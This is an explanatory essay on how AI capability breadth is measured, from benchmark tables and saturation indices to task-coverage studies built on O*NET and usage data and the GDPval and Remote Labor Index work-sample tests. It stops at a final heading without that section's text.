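# Measuring the breadth of AI capability

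## What it means for a model to get better at everything

The breadth of an AI model's capability is the range of tasks it can do to a required standard. It matters to employers deciding what work to hand over to AI, and to researchers and governments trying to judge how far AI has come. Developers often describe a new model as better at everything, and they usually support this with a table of test scores in which the new model has most of the top results.

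Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 is a typical case. In the launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, two Google DeepMind executives wrote that the model "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro", its predecessor, "on every major AI benchmark". The accompanying table had twenty rows. Gemini 3 Pro led on nineteen and came third on the other, a software-repair test called SWE-bench Verified. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of why one statistical dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores, opens with the nineteen-of-twenty result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, a commentary written at the launch, said the model led on 95% of the tests that companies use to measure AI.

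That 95% is a share of the twenty tests Google chose for one table. Nobody had counted the tests Google left out or worked out what portion of useful tasks these twenty represent. A model can also rank first with a low score. Gemini 3 Pro led on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with 91.9%, but it also led on the mathematics test MathArena Apex with only 23.4%.

### Tasks, benchmarks and saturation

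A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as reconciling two sets of accounts or finding the fault in a program. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The task universe is the full set of tasks that a claim about breadth covers. "Everything" refers to a task universe, while a release table gives scores on a few benchmarks. If the benchmark tasks were a random sample of the universe, a reader could use ordinary statistics to generalize from the table to the universe, as a pollster generalizes from a thousand voters to a country. The tasks are not a random sample, so generalizing from them needs some other argument.

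A capability profile lists a model's scores by area instead of merging them into one number. Google DeepMind published something close to a profile for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model it announced in October 2026. The table has seventeen rows under eight headings, including computer use, long context and cybersecurity. Such a list is easy to misread. Carbon scored 96.2% on GraphWalks, a long-context test, and 9.6% on SWE-sweep, a coding test, but it had the best score in the table on both, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of the tests more than any weakness in coding. Calling a model weak in an area requires a common standard, usually the performance of some group of people.

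A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated if the top models' scores cluster well below that level, because a better model could still score higher.

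They measure the bunching with an index. Let s₁ be the best model's score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, on a benchmark of n questions. Then:

- SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ], an estimate of the noise in the gap between the two scores
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, the gap measured in units of that noise
- S = exp(−R²), the saturation index, which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise

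If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best scores 90%, SE is about 0.09 and R is about 0.22. S is then 0.95, which Akhtar and colleagues label very high. If the two scores are 60% and 40%, S falls to about 0.19, which they label low.

A study of 60 language benchmarks found saturation in 29 of them, and more often in older ones. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than the count of saturated ones. The saturation formula uses √n where a textbook standard error would use n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Using n instead barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The index is also high whenever the top models' scores are close together, so a high value can mean that progress has stalled rather than that scores are near the maximum. In either case, the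 benchmark cannot separate the top models, so including it in a release table adds very little evidence about which of them is better.

### Four readings of the claim

"Better at everything" can mean at least four things.

- Coverage: the model reaches a stated standard on a larger share of the task universe. To compute it, add up the tasks on which the score meets the pass mark and divide by the total. Each task can count equally, or in proportion to something like the hours people spend on it.
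- Co-movement: scores on different tests rise together from one model to the next.
- Evenness: the model's weak areas catch up with its strong ones, so its profile becomes less jagged.
- Dominance: no task gets worse.

The benchmark tables published with new models most directly support the claim that scores on different benchmarks move together. Epoch AI found that a single statistical dimension accounts for about half the variation in its collection of benchmark scores, with every benchmark contributing in the same direction. This is a tendency across many models, so a particular model could still get worse on some benchmarks.

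Dominance leaves no such room, and Google's sentence about "every major AI benchmark" is a dominance claim limited to major benchmarks. It held for the published table, where Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all twenty rows. Newer models do not always dominate older ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) that the May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on some evaluations than the March version, and that a June update reversed the losses. More recently, Google DeepMind gave scores on sixteen rows for both Gemini 4 Carbon and the slightly earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon is ahead on fifteen but behind on RiemannBench, a mathematics test, by 72% to 76%. It would take a statistical test to judge whether those four points are a real decline or noise.

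If a model gets no worse at any task, its coverage cannot fall, whatever the pass mark, because every task that met the mark before still meets it. Its average score and its floor, the level in its weakest area, cannot fall either. But a model can improve on every task and still become more uneven, for example by gaining twenty points where it was strong and one point where it was weak. A model can also become more even by getting worse, if its strong areas drop toward its weak ones. Coverage can rise while performance on some tasks declines, as long as more tasks rise above the pass mark than fall below it.

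### Two models on five tasks

An invented example shows how much the measures' results can differ. It assumes that scores are comparable across tasks. Model A scores 60 on each of five tasks. Model B is excellent at three of them and poor at one.

| | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 60 | 90 | B |
| Task 2 | 60 | 95 | B |
| Task 3 | 60 | 90 | B |
| Task 4 | 60 | 55 | A |
| Task 5 | 60 | 30 | A |
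| Peak (best task) | 60 | 95 | B |
| Average | 60 | 72 | B |
| Floor (worst task) | 60 | 30 | A |
| Coverage at a pass mark of 50 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | A |

A developer replacing A with B could truthfully advertise a 12-point rise in the average and a 35-point rise in the peak, but a customer who relies on task 5 would see the score halve. B scores higher on three of the five tasks and lower on the other two, so neither model dominates the other, and the scores have not moved together.

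The coverage result depends on the pass mark. At 50, A passes five tasks and B passes four. At 70, B passes three and A passes none. At 30, both pass all five. A coverage figure therefore means little without its pass mark, which should depend on how the model will be used. Half marks may be enough for a first draft that an editor will rework, but would be useless for payroll. The choice of average also matters, since some averages give more weight to low scores and would shrink or reverse B's lead.

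Real leaderboards show the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a combined index of nine tests in October 2026 with a score of 59, but it ranked first on only four of the nine. On AA-Briefcase, which tests office-style knowledge work, it was rated 1609, behind at least three other models, the best of them Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1678. Google's own table for Carbon has one row for the combined index and another for Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the four tests on which Carbon led, so that test counts twice. Adding up first places in a table treats such overlapping rows as separate evidence.

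### The Levels of AGI grid

Researchers had tried to define breadth well before these tables, mostly in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) objected to defining AGI by breadth alone. They were responding to some writers' claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task. Morris and colleagues argued that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably has breadth but does not perform well enough.

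"Levels of AGI" (2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. The rows show performance, or depth, which compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means comparing it only with fluent, literate adults. The columns show generality, or breadth, which is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". By this definition, a system becomes more general when it reaches the threshold on more tasks.

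| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | not yet achieved |
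| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo (the game of Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structure) | not yet achieved |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. It does not need to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They also wanted developers to publish each model's mixture of levels, in effect a capability profile.

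A model's rating can depend on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose the scores in the five-task example were percentiles of skilled adults. Model B would be at Expert level on three of the five tasks, and Model A would be Competent on all five. If a bare majority is enough, B ranks one level above A. Under a rule requiring 90% of tasks, a model would have to reach a level on all five to earn it, so B's 30th percentile on task 5 would put it below Competent, while A would keep its rating. Morris and colleagues declined to set the share. They expected it to be very high, though probably short of 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent.

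They also left open which tasks belong in the set and whether some should be compulsory. No list could contain every task a general system might do, so they proposed, but did not build, a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the grid as a first step but finds that existing efforts still miss the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of human mental abilities to fill the gap.

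### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees of generality

The definition of generality that Morris and colleagues give allows for any amount of breadth, but their grid has only two columns for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this narrow/general split. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how narrow or how general it is. They have regulation in mind: a failure in a specialized system tends to stay in one sector, whereas a general system can carry the same problem into many. Above a null value, G.0, for a system that can perform no task in any domain, they set five degrees:

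- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives. They place AlphaGo here.
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks with a common structure. Waymo's self-driving car is here, because driving bundles route planning, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules.
- G.3: several domains that draw on different mental abilities, for example language, logic and creative work. ChatGPT-3.5 is here, and so is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control.
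- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

The scale separates AlphaGo from a Waymo car, whereas a two-way split would class both as narrow. It is much less informative about general-purpose models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, yet they place both at G.3. This is partly because the degrees are defined by words such as "mastery" and "successfully" and have no graded standard of performance like the percentiles in the grid. It is also because the steps are wide. G.3 runs from a handful of domains to half of all human cognitive work, so a model could improve on every task it is given and remain at G.3. Locating the boundary with G.4 would require an agreed list of domains, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not supply.

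## Counting the work tasks that AI could do or already does

Coverage is a fraction, so computing it requires a list of tasks for the denominator. For paid work, researchers usually take that list from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. To count the tasks in the numerator, some researchers ask raters which tasks AI could speed up, to measure exposure. Others look at records of what people use AI for.

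### How O\*NET divides work into tasks

O\*NET describes 1,016 occupations and, according to its release notes, has task statements for 923 of them. The best-known exposure study, from 2023, used a version with 19,265 tasks. Each task belongs to one occupation. Acute care nurses, for example, set up and monitor invasive equipment such as ventilators. O\*NET also lists work activities that apply across occupations, at three levels of detail (general, intermediate and detailed). The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) reports that critics of an earlier government directory had complained that its job-by-job descriptions offered no common language for comparing jobs.

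The 2,087 detailed activities make comparison easier but leave out information. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and to an online merchant who emails a delivery confirmation. A rater who sees only the activity cannot tell which worker AI is supposed to help.

O\*NET marks some of an occupation's tasks as core and others as supplemental, and it surveys workers on how important, relevant and frequent each task is. Economists used these data long before language models. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) lists earlier estimates of how many jobs could move abroad or be done from home.

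### Exposure scoring

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether access to a large language model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Their rubric has three grades:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

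The human raters were the authors and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They graded the detailed work activities and some of the tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, graded every task with a slightly reworded rubric. Nobody tested whether a model could do the tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues turned the grades into three scores for each occupation. Writing E1 and E2 for the shares of its tasks with those grades:

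- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, with two graded E1, four E2 and four E0, its α is 0.2, its β is 0.4 and its ζ is 0.6. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in most of their occupation scores.

| Score | Average over all tasks, human raters | Average over all tasks, GPT-4 | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed, human raters |
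|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.15 | 0.14 | 3% |
| β | 0.31 | 0.35 | 19% |
| ζ | 0.47 | 0.56 | 49% |

The best-known result, which uses β, is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. But the last column ranges from 3% to 49%, and its rows differ only in how much weight they give to tasks whose exposure depends on software that nobody had built yet.

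The ratings are informed guesses, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters did not come from a wide range of occupations. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of α grades, which mark the tasks a chatbot could already speed up, but two raters who each marked about 15% of tasks at random would agree on about 75%, because most tasks get no mark. The correlation between the two sets of α grades was only 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 grade to only about a third of the tasks that humans gave it to. Agreement was much stronger on ζ, which covers the tasks AI might eventually speed up, at 82.1% compared with about 50% expected by chance.

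Eloundou and colleagues defend the method by noting that human and GPT-4 scores agree well when averaged over whole occupations. They present exposure as a rough guide to potential economic impact and do not forecast when anyone will adopt the technology. However, a task graded in 2023 keeps its grade whatever later models can do, so the scores cannot show whether a new model covers more work than the last one unless someone rates the tasks again.

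### The Anthropic Economic Index

Usage records at least change over time. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, produced the first Economic Index for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers sampled one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts, leaving out business customers.
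2. Claude matched each conversation to the closest O\*NET task. Because there are nearly 20,000 tasks, the researchers arranged them in a tree, and Claude worked down from broad groups to a single task.
3. A task counted as used if it turned up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
4. For each occupation, the researchers divided the number of used tasks by the total number of tasks.

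The last step calculates the share of each occupation's tasks for which people used Claude, and the headline figure depends on how large that share must be for an occupation to count. In the first sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, people used Claude for at least a tenth of the tasks in 57% of occupations, at least a quarter in 36%, at least half in 11% and at least three-quarters in 4%. Physical therapists just reached the one-quarter threshold. People used Claude for the job's research and patient education, but not for hands-on treatment.

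A year later, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) put the one-quarter figure at 49%. This figure pools all the samples so far, so a task that has appeared once stays on the list and the total cannot fall. Some of the rise from 36% may therefore come from taking more samples. The next report (Anthropic, 2026), which covered February 2026, found the figure almost unchanged at about 49%, since nearly every task in the new sample had appeared before. In the three months between the two samples, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude's consumer site. People spread their use over more of the familiar tasks but took up few new ones, even though Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, during that time.

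A match between a conversation and a task is weak evidence that AI can do the task. Handa and colleagues give the example of someone asking for a basic omelette recipe, which does not require a chef's expertise. They also could not see what users did with the answers. Appel and colleagues add that people choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, recorded success rates will be higher than the rate across all tasks.

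Usage records can also understate what AI can do. Raters gave authorizing drug refills the highest exposure rating, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, the need for special software or the need for a human check can keep people from using AI for tasks it could do. One company's records also omit the use of competitors' products, so the usage profile depends partly on whose conversations researchers count. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applied a similar method to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found relatively less use for educational tasks and more for protective services, such as policing, than Anthropic's index had.

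In the latest Economic Index report, published in June by Anthropic (2026), about 9,700 survey respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than the coverage Anthropic had observed for their occupations, but lower than the theoretical exposure scores. This supports the view that usage records undercount what AI can do, though the respondents were regular Claude users and about 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

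### Combining exposure, use and success

Two measures from early 2026 try to repair the simple count. Appel and colleagues define effective AI coverage as the share of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully:

effective coverage = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of working time that goes to task i, and sᵢ is Claude's average success rate on it, with zero for tasks that do not appear in the data. The results can differ a lot from a count of tasks. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time, so their effective coverage is among the highest of any occupation. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but their effective coverage is lower because it does not cover the laboratory work that takes the most time. The weak part of the formula is sᵢ, because Claude itself judges whether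 each conversation succeeded.

In March 2026 Anthropic published another measure, observed exposure, which combines the 2023 ratings with usage data. A task counts only if the raters thought a language model could speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. Use in which a person works alongside Claude gets half the weight of fully automated use. Anthropic then averages over the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by the working time they take. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%.

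For computing and mathematics jobs as a group, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Fortune (2026) reported that language models are "theoretically capable of handling 94% of their tasks", but the underlying ratings measure whether a model could halve the time a person takes, which is a much easier standard to meet than doing the task. The gap between the two figures comes partly from slow adoption, and partly from giving collaborative use half weight and leaving out other companies' models. The 30% of workers with zero observed exposure are those whose tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's data, which does not establish that AI can do none of their work.

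The combination provides a check on the 2023 raters. About 97% of observed Claude use fell on tasks they had graded as exposed. If use had been spread evenly over all O\*NET tasks, only about half would have. So the raters were good at ruling tasks out, but the check is less informative about the tasks they ruled in, because hardly anyone has tried many of those with Claude. Observed exposure is also slightly related to official job forecasts. For each additional 10 points of coverage, projected employment growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship.

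The US government has since combined both kinds of evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) place occupations in four groups, from low to very high exposure. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that the bureau's dataset draws on five outside measures, two of them built from observed AI use. The categories are relative, so they are useful for comparing occupations but do not give the share of work that AI can do.

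### How weights change the answer

Suppose an office manager has five tasks and AI can do two of them. O\*NET does not include prices for tasks, but Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who perform it. The rates below are invented, but based on the same method.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly rate | Weekly value | AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter records and invoices | 18 | $20 | $360 | yes |
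| Draft routine letters | 4 | $25 | $100 | yes |
| Inspect the premises | 3 | $40 | $120 | no |
| Negotiate with suppliers | 5 | $60 | $300 | no |
| Supervise and train staff | 10 | $50 | $500 | no |
| Total | 40 | | $1,380 | |

- Equal weights: 2 of 5 tasks, or 40%.
- Working time: 22 of 40 hours, or 55%.
- Wages: $460 of $1,380, or 33%.

All three figures are correct. Weighting by working time suits estimates of how much of the manager's week could change, and weighting by wages suits estimates of how much of the work's value AI could take on. Equal weights are the easiest to compute, but the resulting figure depends on how the list's compilers divided the job. If they had listed records and invoices as separate tasks, coverage would rise to 3 of 6, or 50%, with no change in the job or the AI. The time and wage figures would stay the same.

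Accounting for success rates lowers the result. If AI succeeds 90% of the time on data entry and 50% on letters, the time-weighted figure drops from 55% to 45.5%. None of these figures measures the effect on the manager's employment, which also depends on whether the remaining tasks delay the rest.

Good data on how long tasks take are hard to find. O\*NET records only how often workers do a task, so Appel and colleagues used separate time estimates. A task's share of AI use is a poor substitute for its share of working time. In a study of researchers that Anthropic released in November 2026, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

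### Old task lists and unwritten skills

O\*NET's maintainers update it in parts. O\*NET's *What's New?* reports that the August 2026 release refreshed task ratings for 205 occupations, under a quarter of those with task lists, and added emerging tasks for 49. A job that AI has already changed may therefore keep an old description for some time. Workers who take part in the surveys can write in missing tasks, but a new task does not enter the denominator until somebody adds it to the list. Handa and colleagues note that their software can also group conversations without O\*NET, which would help to detect new kinds of work.

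It is harder to correct a task list for skills that nobody writes down. Eloundou and colleagues warned that a task list may leave out things a person must know to do a job well, and that their analysis would largely fail if jobs do not really break down into tasks. Anthropic's June survey offers some support for this worry. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and an understanding of the situation. But experienced workers may have different duties, so the survey does not settle the matter. Test sets such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closer to settling it because they give models samples of real paid work.

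### Physical work

Physical work belongs in the denominator when the claim is about all paid work, and leaving it out makes AI capability look broader. In the office manager's case, dropping the inspection of the premises would raise time-weighted coverage from 55% to 59%. If the claim is only about computer-based work, it is reasonable to exclude physical tasks, as long as the developer says so.

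Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of working hours. Physical work as a whole must then take up about 45% of hours. Tasks exposed to robots or language models together make up about 80% of working time. If we assume for simplicity that no task is exposed to both, language models account for the other 46% of working time, which is equivalent to about 84% of the time spent on non-physical work.

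These are again estimates of what is technically possible. When Anthropic counts only tasks for which a robot would also be cost-competitive with a human worker, the share of job tasks drops to 0.3%. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

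## Testing models on samples of paid work

In a work-sample test, a model does the kind of job people are paid to do, and people who know the work judge the result. Exposure ratings and usage records don't include this judgment. The two best-known tests were published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 and gave very different results for the same models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat a human professional about 39% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

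### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval takes its name from gross domestic product (GDP), which OpenAI's researchers used to decide what work to test. They built it in four steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, healthcare, finance and government.
2. In each sector they picked the highest-earning occupations that are mostly digital, 44 in all. GPT-4o labeled each O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its weighted total.
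3. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced in response.
4. Reviewers checked each task about five times and sent it back for changes until it was realistic and another member of the occupation could do it from the material supplied.

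*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three such tests written for Epoch AI, describes some of the published tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote in Excel. The model gets the request and a price list, and must look up the World Health Organization standards the quote has to meet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, according to OpenAI, but half take four hours or less.

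The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and based its headline results on those. The 220 tasks involve 63% of O\*NET's broad work activities but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks (14%), so they are a thin sample even of the occupations OpenAI chose. The selection rule allows occupations with up to 40% of their work away from a computer, but GDPval doesn't test that work. It also excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, talking to other people or extensive unwritten know-how.

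### Blind comparison with professionals

An expert in the task's occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabeled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. Each model attempted every published task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. This gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, each taking more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

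Claude Opus 4.1 had the best rate at launch, doing as well as or better than an expert 47.6% of the time. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* listed GPT-5 at 38.8% and two earlier OpenAI models, o3 at 34.1% and GPT-4o at 12.4%. The article described these rates as how often AI did better than an expert, but Claude's includes ties.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. An expert could have guessed which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts also considered appearance. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so a customer who cares only about the numbers might have ranked GPT-5 above Claude.

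Work that loses to the human version can still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic and nearly half acceptable but weaker than the human version. They judged the remaining 23% better than the human version after all. If that sample was typical, about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use (29% of the 61% that lost). Counting every usable deliverable as a pass would therefore have given GPT-5 a rate of about 82%, more than twice its published rate.

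Checking the work takes time, however. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the task whenever it fell short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

In the formula, M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 produced its work in four or five minutes, about 90 times faster than a person, but the formula gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, only 11% less than the expert would need alone. With these figures, a model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves any time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so trying it would have slowed the expert down.

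Rates rose quickly after the launch. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had reached 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). The gap between the two is therefore three points if ties count and ten if they do not. Newer models also have a small unfair advantage, because about 5% of the published tasks ask for something like an outlook for the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

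### Differences between occupations

GDPval's results vary widely by occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model did poorly in some of the 44 occupations, while several came close to parity with professionals in others. By sector, the strongest models were nearest to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in eight of the nine sectors, according to TechRadar.

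The rates for individual occupations are much less certain than the overall rate because each is based on only five published tasks. If a model won every comparison on one of those tasks instead of losing them all, its rate for that occupation would rise by 20 points. Making nine comparisons per task reduces the noise from individual experts, but five tasks are still too few to represent a whole occupation.

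An overall rate can also rise a long way while some occupations do not move. In this invented example, each of five occupations has 30 tasks:

| Occupation | Older model passes | Newer model passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 | +15 |
| Editor | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 | +12 |
| Sales manager | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | +9 |
| Industrial engineer | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 |
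| Video producer | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 |
| All | 48 of 150 (32%) | 84 of 150 (56%) | +36 |

The overall rate goes up by 24 points. The engineer and the video producer would notice no difference.

For the same reason, GDPval's headline rate can't show how widely models improved across occupations. The best rate rose from 47.6% to 74%, or 26.4 points. If every occupation had started at 47.6%, perfect scores in 23 of them would more than account for that rise, even if the other 21 had not changed. The gains were probably spread more widely than that, but only the results for each occupation can show whether they were.

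### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the test. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that require physical labor, that take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, or that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also excluded projects that involve working with a client or in a team.

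The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, and paid them about $41 for each past project. After several rounds of checks, the final set covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, plus some work from outside them. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements, games and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

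Each project has a brief, input files and the freelancer's deliverable. Evaluators open the human and AI versions side by side and put the AI's work into one of three grades:

- It satisfies the brief less well or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would reject it.
- It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- It meets that standard and is better overall.

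Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects in the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This offers limited support because almost every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex, which would require more experienced evaluators and more than the 11 minutes they spent on average.

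### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Manus's six were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so its rate weighted by price was only 1.2%. Evaluators found 46% of all AI deliverables to be of poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted or in an unusable format. One typical failure was an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

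| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Some of the rise probably comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also acted as a demanding client, sending work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out.

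The longer hours and extra software cannot have done much by themselves, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had improved versions of both and scored only 3.75% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The critic may have helped more, but the July models all had one and their rates still ranged from 6.3% for GPT-5.5 to 15.8% for Fable 5. Fable 5 had a larger budget, though, of $150 per project compared with $50, because it costs more to run.

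Fable 5's score also changed slightly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, gave it as 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model then tested.

The largest jump came with the November release announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still failed to match the freelancer on well over half the projects. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals for automation rates, but with 240 projects, the standard error on a rate of 21% is roughly 2.6 points. The gap between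 Opus 5.5 and Astra is a single project and could easily be chance, but Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over both is far too large to be.

### Why the two tests disagreed

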